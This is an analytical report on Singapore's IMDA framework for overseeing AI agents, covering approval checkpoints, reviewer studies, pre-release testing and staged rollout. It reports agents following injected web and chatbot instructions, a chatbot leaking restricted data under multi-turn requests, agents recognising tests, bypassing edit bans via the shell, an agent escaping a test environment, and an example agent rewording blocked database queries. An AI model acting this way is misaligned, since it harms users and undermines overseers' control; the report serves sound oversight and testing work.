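How long an approval lasts doesn't match the risk very well. Approval for a shell command lasts longer than approval for an edit to one file, even though a shell command can do more harm, such as deleting a whole folder. Tencent's *Permission Rules* explains that when an engineer selects "don't ask again", CodeBuddy saves a rule based on the start of the command. Suppose an engineer approves "git status", which only lists changed files. If the saved rule covers everything that starts with "git", CodeBuddy can later use "git push" to send code to another computer without asking.

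CodeBuddy can still require the user's approval for a suspicious variant of a command they already approved. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads a page of documentation. A later command downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy splits such combined commands into parts, and the command can run without approval only if a saved rule covers every part.

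A second check looks for signs that someone has tampered with a command. According to Tencent's *Security*, suspicious commands need the user's approval even if the user has approved them before. But under Tencent's permission rules, an engineer's own "allow" rules bypass this check, so an engineer who allows all shell commands loses much of the protection.

CodeBuddy can read files without approval because reading changes nothing, but a file may contain passwords that the agent could later reveal. Tencent therefore recommends rules that forbid reading such files. It also warns that CodeBuddy can still change a file it is forbidden to edit by running a short program from the shell. Only a sandbox around the shell prevents this.

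### Four triggers for a checkpoint

In January, IMDA listed four kinds of action for which organisations should consider requiring human approval, and it kept them in May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites all four and calls meaningful human control over increasingly autonomous agents a central governance challenge. The coding examples below are illustrations.

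| Trigger | IMDA's examples | For a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law; actions that may create liability | Changing the code that calculates customers' bills |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Deleting a database that has no backup |
| Atypical | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Reading personnel files while fixing a website |
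| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen | Any change to a project the engineer considers delicate |

CodeBuddy's defaults follow these triggers only roughly, because they depend on the tool being used rather than the consequences of the action. Correcting a spelling mistake and changing the billing code are both edits, so both produce the same kind of approval request. Tencent deals with this partly by letting each user or organisation set a default for each project. An internal documentation site might allow routine edits without approval, while a project with access to live systems would have stricter rules.

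Users may not set such boundaries well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

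The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed everything, by 20.1 percentage points. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead themselves. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the reason for the gap.

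IMDA presents user-defined boundaries as an addition to the organisation's own, which is safer than relying on users alone. CodeBuddy supports this because a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. A company could forbid deleting live databases and let engineers decide how often they want to approve edits.

### What an approval request should contain

In January, IMDA advised organisations to make approval requests easy to digest and to consider what kind of response they need. In the May text, it recommends a short, clear request that states the risk, instead of a long log. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but the reviewer may need to edit a plan with many steps before the agent starts. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason.

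CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. IMDA's example is a line of code that copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it under the current date. CodeBuddy tells the engineer what the command will do, where the copy will go and that the original database will not change. An engineer who cannot read the command can still notice if the copy is going to the wrong folder.

Unclear approval requests have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough. One such request was to run a program called "setup.py", which looks routine but can contain any instructions. A plain-language explanation would help only if CodeBuddy had read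 the program first. If the same model writes both the command and the explanation, an attacker who deceives the model may also corrupt the explanation.

### How many errors people catch

Even a clear request is useful only if someone reads it. Besides automation bias, IMDA warns of alert fatigue, in which reviewers see so many requests that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in the company's own coding agent as "approval fatigue".

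Anthropic has also measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, in a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

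Anthropic used these results to justify making its checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, whereas engineers protecting their own code may be more careful. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Singapore and MIT studied less obvious mistakes. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

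Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required test, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero.

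Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports the advice in IMDA's May text that reviewers should have enough expertise to judge what they approve. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software for them but can't tell whether the code is sound.

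Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine the agents' requests less closely.

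Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and people may misreport their habits, but the survey gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make reviewers more careful.

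These results suggest that approval is a weak safeguard when people must give it dozens of times a day. They are weaker evidence about the rare, significant checkpoints that IMDA recommends, because none of the three studies tested trained reviewers who saw only a few important requests. Anthropic's usage figures give some reason to think such checkpoints could work better. Its users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect preference rather than caution, but they show that people do read plans.

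Where a mistake would be disastrous, a deployer should therefore back up approval with a structural control, such as a blocked tool.

### Override rates, response times and planted errors

In January, IMDA advised organisations to audit whether human oversight still works. In May, it added two metrics, response times and the override rate (the share of an agent's actions that people reject or modify).

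An override rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If reviewers reject only bad requests:

override rate = share of requests that are bad × share of bad requests that the reviewer catches

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 requests a month and reject ten, so both report the same override rate of 1%. In the first team, the agent made ten bad requests and the reviewer caught them all. In the second, the agent made 100 bad requests and the reviewer caught ten, so 90 went ahead.

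The company could tell them apart with planted errors. It adds 50 harmful requests to each team's queue over several months, and makes sure that none can run even if someone approves it. The first reviewer catches 49 of the 50, or 98%. The second catches five, or 10%. Dividing the ten monthly rejections of real requests by these rates gives an estimate of how many bad requests each agent makes:

First team: 10 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 10

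Second team: 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100

The second estimate is rough, because with only 50 planted errors the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. Even at 22%, the agent would make about 45 bad requests a month, and the reviewer would approve most of them. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every command to delete a database may still miss a small change to a refund calculation.

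Response times have a similar weakness. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. But correcting a defect takes time too, so the difference does not show how much longer the successful participants spent looking for it. A company would do better to compare response times for similar requests, because two seconds is enough to review a folder listing but not a 40-line script.

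The May text also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This works when most reviewers are careful, but if nearly everyone on a team approves everything, the outlier may be the only person who reads the requests.

Showing reviewers what they missed might improve their work. Participants in the Singapore and MIT experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that gain may have come from practice. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that one training session a year would not be enough.

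### When nobody is available to approve

In May, IMDA also advised organisations to refuse an action by default when the approval process fails, including when the supervisor is unreachable or the agent attempts something new that the organisation has no approval policy for.

When CodeBuddy runs without a screen on which to ask for approval, it treats the unanswered request as a refusal. If an engineer leaves it to update a program overnight and it reaches a command that needs approval, such as one that deletes a folder, it won't run the command. The work may be unfinished in the morning as a result. However, Tencent notes that one common setting for unattended use turns off the trust check for new projects and MCP servers.

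*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, raises the problem that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach its goal. It also cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Similarly, an engineer may give CodeBuddy a permanent approval by selecting "don't ask again" just to stop the interruptions.

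A company cannot solve the problem by asking for more approvals. Suppose it has 200 engineers whose agents each make 100 requests a day, and a proper review takes 30 seconds:

200 × 100 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds ≈ 167 hours a day

That is the full working day of about 21 people, which bears out IMDA's concession that continuous oversight is impractical at scale.

### X0PA's recruitment checkpoints

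X0PA, which sells recruitment software, uses fewer but more important checkpoints than Tencent. In the May case study, its agents score and rank job candidates, but recruiters and hiring managers decide at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. They see each candidate's score and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override the ranking. X0PA trains them to watch for cases the agents handle badly, such as candidates with unusual career paths or little recorded history.

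These checkpoints catch candidates the agent ranks too high more easily than those it ranks too low. Suppose 300 people apply for a nursing job and the recruiter reads the top 30 applications. A nurse who spent six years caring for a parent ranks 210th because the agent treats the gap as missing experience. The recruiter never opens her application, so he can't override her ranking. If he rejects six of the top 30, his override rate is 20%, which looks healthy even though he missed her. The company could check for such mistakes by having him read a random sample of the lower-ranked applications without seeing their scores.

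X0PA can use recruiters' corrections to improve the system. That should help when recruiters correct mistakes, but if they consistently prefer graduates of a few universities, the agents may learn the same preference. Someone other than the recruiters therefore needs to review the corrections before the system learns from them.

### Who is accountable inside the organisation

IMDA says that deployers and the people who oversee their agents remain accountable for what the agents do. In January, it suggested how an organisation could divide the work among four groups. PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, provided an example in May. Its internal development team, AI Factory, built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis for internal reports. The matches in the right-hand column are approximate.

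| IMDA's group | Main duties | Closest role at PwC Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data and escalation procedures | The use case owner confirms that there is a real business need and remains accountable for responsible use |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent; educate users | The AI Factory builds the system, sets its guardrails and manages updates |
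| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline security; look for weaknesses | The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess risks and advises on controls |
| Users | Follow policies, attend training and report faults | Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it |

Suppose a draft cites a repealed tax rule. The specialist should catch the error, and the AI Factory should find out why the agents retrieved an old source. Without a use case owner, the specialist could blame the sources and the AI Factory could point out that the specialist approved the draft. The owner has to decide whether to suspend the system until someone fixes it.

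Naming an owner does not make the error easier to find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the outputs does not reliably catch agents' mistakes, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. PwC's specialists would be more likely to notice the repealed rule if they could also see which sources the agents had used and how old those sources were.

### Responsibility between companies

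Responsibility is harder to allocate when several companies are involved. IMDA's May revision sets out a chain from model developers, through providers of tools, platforms and complete agent systems, to the deployer and its end users. One company can have several of these roles, as Tencent does by building CodeBuddy and deploying it to its own engineers.

A bank that bought CodeBuddy would be only the deployer. Tencent would supply the agent, and a third company might run an MCP server that connects the agent to the bank's list of software faults. Tencent says it does not manage or audit any MCP servers, and that users are responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them. If the server stole the bank's code, the bank could find that nobody had checked the server. Tencent's terms also rely on the kind of review that most participants in the experiments did poorly.

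Since January, IMDA has advised deployers to settle such matters in their contracts, including security, performance guarantees and data protection. They should also check whether a product offers narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the agent's actions. In the May text, IMDA recommends asking suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A contract can settle who pays for a failure, subject to the law on liability, but the deployer remains accountable to its customers.

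Contracts should also cover changes to the product. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated checker, rather than manual approval, the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several plans, including Team. Companies whose administrators had already fixed the setting kept manual approval. But a Team customer that relied on its engineers' approvals and had never fixed the setting could have lost that checkpoint without deciding to. Anthropic's tests suggest that the automated checker catches more of the dangerous commands, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

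## Google and the Singapore government: testing agents before release

It is safest to test whether a payment limit or an approval rule works before the agent handles real customers or money. Google and three Singapore agencies (CSA, GovTech and IMDA) ran such a test on computer-use agents for about four months from August 2025, and IMDA added a case study of the trial to the framework in May 2026. Google had an interest in the outcome because it supplied the technology. Teo announced in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that Google would give the agencies early access to Project Mariner, its computer-use tool.

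### Three tasks in a browser

The partners chose three tasks with different levels of risk. The results in the table come from CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) and Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*, which summarizes the partners' full report.

| Task | What the agent had to do | What it did well |
|---|---|---|
| Software quality checks | Look for faults in government websites | Measured response times, tried the search function, and found planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text |
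| Safety tests of chatbots | Type test prompts into a chatbot and record the replies | Entered prompts with close to full accuracy, in several languages and formats |
| Applications for social assistance | Guide a citizen or social worker through an application | Noticed missing or inconsistent details and asked about them |

Planting faults is a good way to test the first task because the testers know the right answers. But CSA does not say how many faults the testers planted, or how often the agent reported a fault that wasn't there. Neither CSA nor IMDA gives failure rates for the other two tasks, so their accounts show what can go wrong but not how often.

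In the chatbot tests, the agent had trouble reproducing long replies, which IMDA blames on its reading the screen through screenshots. Such errors can make a safety test miss harmful output. If a chatbot gives four harmless paragraphs and then a dangerous instruction, and the agent leaves out the instruction, whoever grades the record will pass the chatbot. Ordinary software that copies the text directly from the page would be more reliable, and CSA suggests looking for techniques to supplement screenshots where accuracy matters.

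The model's default content filters also hindered testing early in the trial by blocking some of the harmful prompts that a safety test has to include. CSA recommends safe default settings that testers can adjust within limits.

The social assistance task tested whether the agent could keep irrelevant personal details out of an application. The testers gave it more information than the form required, and in a significant number of cases it included some of the extra details. For example, an applicant for help with rent might mention her sister's illness, and the agent might add it to the form. The testers logged the agent's reasoning at each step and found two causes. Sometimes the agent treated the extra details as relevant, and sometimes it treated everything it received as required.

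IMDA suggests that such findings can lead to more specific instructions for the agent. Under IMDA's own ranking of controls, withholding details the agent doesn't need would be safer. That is difficult with a computer-use agent, because a screenshot captures whatever is on the screen, including identity numbers or bank balances that nobody meant to share.

The testers also tried prompt injection. In the social assistance task, the agent occasionally misread text on a web page as an instruction and went to another, potentially malicious site. In the chatbot task, the testers built a hostile chatbot whose replies included instructions to open web addresses, and the agent sometimes followed them. IMDA names two remedies, a list of permitted websites and better prompts. The list is the stronger remedy if the browser enforces it.

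### City Developments: can a user see another department's data?

The property company City Developments wanted to know whether managers could use its internal chatbot, CityInsights, to get information they had no right to see. Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested the system before launch under the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI applications in practice. IMDA also added this case study in May.

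CityInsights answers questions about property, finance, commercial and hospitality data. A supervising agent works out what the user wants and checks the user's role, then passes the question to an agent that specialises in that type of data. Knovel tested seven user accounts against the four types of data, in 28 combinations. Its testers used accounts with restricted access to hold long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might eventually ask about a hotel's revenue.

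Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A tester needs this comparison to tell whether the chatbot leaked real data or made it up. For example, if a restricted user and an authorised user both get a revenue figure of $4.2 million, the system has leaked it. If the authorised user gets $6.8 million instead, the chatbot may have made up the $4.2 million, which requires a different fix.

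The system generally refused direct requests. According to the full case study, *CityInsights*, it also refused an indirectly worded request at the start of a conversation, but complied when a tester made the same request after several legitimate questions. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording alone made it comply, so testing them separately would have missed the failure. The system also sometimes confirmed or corrected restricted information that a tester offered, apparently because of its tendency to be helpful.

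City Developments required the system to block an unauthorised request before retrieving any data. Since the result depended on wording and earlier conversation, the check probably relied on how the model interpreted the request. A database that checked the user's permissions itself would have withheld the hotel's revenue however the user asked.

Knovel also found that the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the data contained a definite value. City Developments fixed the problems, and a second round of tests confirmed that the chatbot no longer leaked data and that its figures were consistent. But the chatbot now refused to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. Knovel blamed excessive tightening. Knovel would have missed the new fault if it had repeated only the tests that the chatbot failed the first time.

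Knovel spent about 240 hours on the work and City Developments spent about 50. It covered roughly 1,000 interactions, but the case study does not report how many of them leaked data.

### What to test, and in what conditions

IMDA's testing advice covers four aspects of an agent's work, which the table applies to the online shop's refund agent. IMDA had already named execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use in January. Its list of the main changes in May mentions only new case studies for the testing advice.

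| Aspect | A possible test | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | A customer reports a cracked kettle | The right amount goes back to the right card |
| Policy compliance | The customer adds that the kettle cut her hand | The agent passes the case to a member of staff, as the shop requires for injuries |
| Tool calling | The customer has two orders for kettles | The agent looks up both orders before it calls the payment tool, and enters the correct one |
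| Robustness | The payment system accepts a refund but returns an error | The agent finds out whether the payment went through before it tries again |

In the second test, an agent that paid the refund immediately would complete the task but break the policy, which is why IMDA wants deployers to test the whole workflow.

IMDA advises testing the agents in a multi-agent system both individually and together. Among other things, it suggests examining what happens to the other agents when an attacker has compromised one. In the shop, the tester could send the payment agent a false report from the agent that reads complaints and see whether the payment agent pays.

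IMDA also wants the test environment to resemble live use as closely as possible. In the Google trial, the agent worked with real chatbots, some of them in a closed test version, and had to cope with slow loading and usage limits that a simplified imitation might not have had. But realistic tests can do damage if the agent has working tools, so IMDA advises deployers to weigh realism against this risk. Chee recalled OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise would be a copy of the payment system that returns realistic errors but moves no money.

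### How many runs are enough

A language model's output varies, so an agent may handle the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next. IMDA therefore recommends running tests many times, on varied data and with small changes in wording. It doesn't specify how many runs to do, but a short calculation shows what a given number can establish.

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance at 5%:

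(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The last column below assumes the shop's agent handles 3,000 complaints a day.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
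| 30 | 9.5% | 285 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 89 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 45 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

A company may tolerate 30 wrong refunds a day if they are small, but none would accept 30 leaks of customer data. The shop would need many thousands of runs to rule out rare, serious failures by repetition alone.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble live ones. Running one complaint 300 times shows whether the agent handles that complaint consistently, but gives little evidence of how it handles others. If the shop changes the model or rewrites the instructions, the 300 successes came from an agent it no longer uses.

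### From testing chatbots to testing agents

IMDA has published two voluntary guides to testing, one for applications such as chatbots and one for agents. The earlier guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), appeared in January. It has three steps: identify the relevant risks and set a pass mark, run the tests, and assess the results. It covers five risks:

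- false or inaccurate answers
- biased decisions
- harmful or otherwise undesirable content
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards

The January kit recommends testing the output first, and then the application's parts, such as the filters or the search of company documents. Testing the parts can reveal faults even when the output looks right. For example, a chatbot may retrieve the wrong policy document but still answer correctly from what the model learned in training.

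The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for each narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. By the calculation above, a test of that size can expose a common fault but can't rule out a rare one.

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own pass mark, and advises setting it before the test so that nobody can change it to suit the results. One of its examples is Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government chatbots, which has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still reach that mark, although GovTech investigates even a single failure in the most serious categories. An agent that makes payments needs a stricter standard than the Litmus default.

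The January kit listed agents as future work. On 14 October, IMDA released the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which extends the earlier kit to systems that act. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the results and the agent's logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and test it again.

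Logs matter more in this kit because testers examine how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result was right. They check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. Part of the fourth step was already in the January kit, which advised retesting after significant changes but concentrated on the period before release.

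IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The kit also draws on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox and on the work of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for safety risks. Several of these companies sell agents, which gave them practical experience but also a commercial interest in how demanding the tests would be.

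### Accrediting the testers

A deployer without its own specialists may want to hire a tester but may not know how to recognise a good one. On 18 May, Teo announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), published by the government's Economic Development Board, reported that the scheme was introduced because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and skilled technical testers were scarce.

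The AI Verify Foundation runs the scheme. It assesses each firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and requires firms to commit to doing business in Singapore. Applicants pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. On 14 October, IMDA announced the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

Most of the five had already taken part in Singapore's testing programmes. IMDA thanked AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan for supporting the January kit, and AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists tests by Knovel, AIDX and Vulcan. The foundation judges applicants against guidelines, and gives the January kit as an example of them. This overlap is hard to avoid with so few experienced testers, but it means some firms helped shape the standard they then had to meet.

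Accreditation covers particular skills, so a firm that has shown it can test chatbots for false answers may not be qualified to test an agent's permissions. The deployer should ask which skills AI Verify Foundation assessed. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also warns that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't guarantee safety. The assessment excludes later changes to the system and risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. Excluding connection risks leaves a large gap for agents, which do much of their work through such connections. The deployer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

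CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, now runs a similar scheme that accredits firms that test the security of AI systems, as Compare the Cloud reported in *Testing the testers*. CREST's scheme covers only security, while Singapore's also covers safety and reliability.

### When a model grades the test

Hundreds of runs, each with dozens of steps, produce more text than people can read, so testers often have another language model grade the results. The January kit warns that such a grader may give different verdicts on the same answer, favour longer answers, or share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect. IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of its verdicts.

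A 2026 test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea encountered some of these problems. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how the institutes tested whether agents could complete realistic multi-step tasks, in settings such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. None of the three agents tested was fully correct and safe in every scenario. They often completed a task but mishandled data along the way, for example by opening information they didn't need, so a score for task completion alone would have missed these failures.

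BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that human reviewers agreed with the model graders on the general direction of the results but not on every judgement. Agents sometimes assumed that an action had succeeded when it had not. If an agent wrongly reports "I have sent the refund", a grader that reads only this closing message may accept it, but a fixed rule that looks for the payment in the shop's records will catch the error. In the framework, IMDA recommends fixed checks for tool calls and a model or a person to assess the agent's reasoning.

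A weak grader also undermines the earlier calculation. If it misses half of all failures, then 300 runs without a reported failure show only that the failures it can detect occur less than about 1% of the time. The true failure rate could be twice as high:

1% ÷ 0.5 = 2%

Planted failures can show how much a grader misses, just as planted errors do for human reviewers.

The two institutes also used language models to play the human users, and these simulated users sometimes misled the agents. When an agent fails such a test, someone has to read the conversation to decide whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

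### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it has recognised the test, and more runs and better graders do not solve this problem. In the Singapore and South Korean exercise, reviewers found simulation-aware behaviour, meaning signs that an agent had recognised its surroundings as artificial. They noticed this while reading the results, so the finding doesn't show how common the behaviour is or how much it changed the scores.

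An agent that notices invented customer names and an empty mailbox might follow the rules more carefully than it would at work, which would make the agent look safer than it is. It might instead take a risk it would otherwise avoid, reasoning that no real customer can be harmed. In both cases the 300 runs come from different conditions than live use, so the 1% limit no longer applies.

Realistic names, records and error messages make it harder for an agent to recognise a test. A deployer can also compare the test logs with logs from the first weeks of live use. If the refund agent asked for approval in 12% of test cases but only 3% of similar live ones, then, whatever the reason, the test was a poor guide to the agent's live behaviour.

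Structural controls are easier to test because they don't depend on what the agent believes. To check a $500 limit on refunds, the shop can send its payment software a $501 refund request without involving the agent.

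## GovTech's coding assistants: gradual release and monitoring

An agent that passes its tests may still fail in live use. Since January, IMDA has therefore advised deployers to release agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. In May, it added an example from GovTech. GovTech gave its own developers Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, both coding agents, in October 2025, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026.

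### Three ways to stage a release

In the January text, IMDA listed three things a deployer can restrict at first: who uses the agent, which tools and protocols it can use, and which systems it can reach. GovTech restricted all three. The second phase of its rollout was just beginning when IMDA published the case study.

| What to restrict | IMDA's example | GovTech's first phase | GovTech's second phase |
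|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Trained or experienced users first | GovTech employees | Developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Tools and protocols | More secure, approved MCP servers first | The agents' built-in features, with no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design program Figma |
| Systems | Lower-risk internal systems first | Systems with less access to data, and no critical infrastructure | Not stated |

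Starting with few users limits how many failures occur before anyone notices a pattern. Suppose a coding agent damages a file once in 2,000 tasks. If 50 developers each give it ten tasks a day, it will damage about one file every four days. With 5,000 developers, it will damage about 25 a day.

A small release provides evidence only about the conditions it covers. The agents in GovTech's first phase had no access to MCP servers, so GovTech couldn't learn from that phase how they would handle a malicious one. GovTech tested its safeguards against outside threats by staging attacks on them. The first phase also produced less experience with Claude Code than with the other two agents. When IMDA published the case study, GovTech's developers had used Claude Code for less than two months and the others for about seven.

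A deployer also learns more by relaxing one restriction at a time. If GovTech admitted contractors and connected Figma in the same week, and the agents then began exposing passwords, GovTech would have trouble telling which change was the cause.

To decide which systems are low-risk, GovTech has begun classifying code separately from data. A program that processes medical records, for example, may be much less sensitive than the records. GovTech's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, told an industry event in May that agencies could not use coding agents safely without this classification, according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*. In his article *From vibe coding to agentic engineering*, he suggested that agents might soon work more independently on systems that are easy to rebuild, while people keep closer control of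 critical national infrastructure.

### What GovTech changed after the first phase

During the first phase, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, and tested rules for MCP servers. Developers could connect only to approved servers, and only from a container (an isolated software environment) that they had to set up on their own machines.

This was too cumbersome, so GovTech replaced the containers with the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *MCP governance* explains that administrators can use such a gateway to vet servers, decide who may use them and audit every interaction. Cloudflare warns of "Shadow MCP", in which employees connect unmanaged servers to sensitive systems. Developers have less reason to do this when the approved route is easier.

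Figma is an example of why developers want these connections. Through MCP, a coding agent can read a page design directly, so the developer doesn't have to describe it in words, according to the Singapore Government Design System's *What is MCP?*. But a design file can also contain text from outsiders, so approving the MCP server doesn't make everything the agent reads through it safe.

GovTech also reduced the number of approval requests, a source of alert fatigue. Developers can now choose to run the agent in a sandbox built into the operating system, where it may run some commands without asking for approval. For example, an agent fixing a calendar program might run its tests 40 times. If the sandbox restricts the agent to the program's folder, a faulty command can't delete the developer's other files, so there is little reason to ask each time. The agent could still ruin the calendar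 program or write a flaw that causes harm once the code leaves the sandbox.

The case study does not include the number of users or incidents, or the standard the agents had to meet before the second phase. Chang reports that developers who used Copilot heavily submitted about twice as many code changes as those who used it little. Busier developers may use Copilot more, so this difference doesn't show that Copilot doubled their output. It also doesn't measure the quality of the extra changes.

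Later government statements concern AI more broadly. In August, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that almost 70% of public officers regularly used AI tools, but that adoption was uneven across agencies. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reported that GovTech was piloting a suite called AI Assistant Desk, which includes its registry of agents, before a wider release later in 2026. In October, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said agencies were still running trials of agents, the journalist Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. None of these statements covers how far the coding agents' second phase has progressed.

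### From a log entry to a shutdown

IMDA recommends monitoring agents once they are in use to stop failures as they happen, trace their causes, and audit the system at regular intervals. The main steps were already in the January text.

The deployer first decides what to log, giving priority to high-risk actions such as payments and changes to databases. In May, IMDA added that deployers should monitor the messages between the user and the agent, the agent's tool calls, and the model's reasoning.

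Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a search page on a government website is slow. The agent is allowed to use a test database but not the live one, which holds residents' records. The test database is too small to reproduce the problem, so the agent tries to use the live one.

| Time | What the agent does | What the surrounding software does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Queries the live database | Refuses and logs the query, and adds a low-priority alert to the day's review list |
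| 10:00:02 | Rewords the query and tries again | Refuses and logs it |
| 10:00:04 | Tries a third time | Refuses and logs it, pauses the agent, and alerts the engineer on duty |
| 10:06:04 | Waits | Shows the engineer the original request, the three queries and the agent's recorded reasoning |

The engineer sees that the agent needed more data, creates a larger set of invented records, and lets it continue. If the log contained only the tool calls, she would know that the agent had kept trying but would have to guess why.

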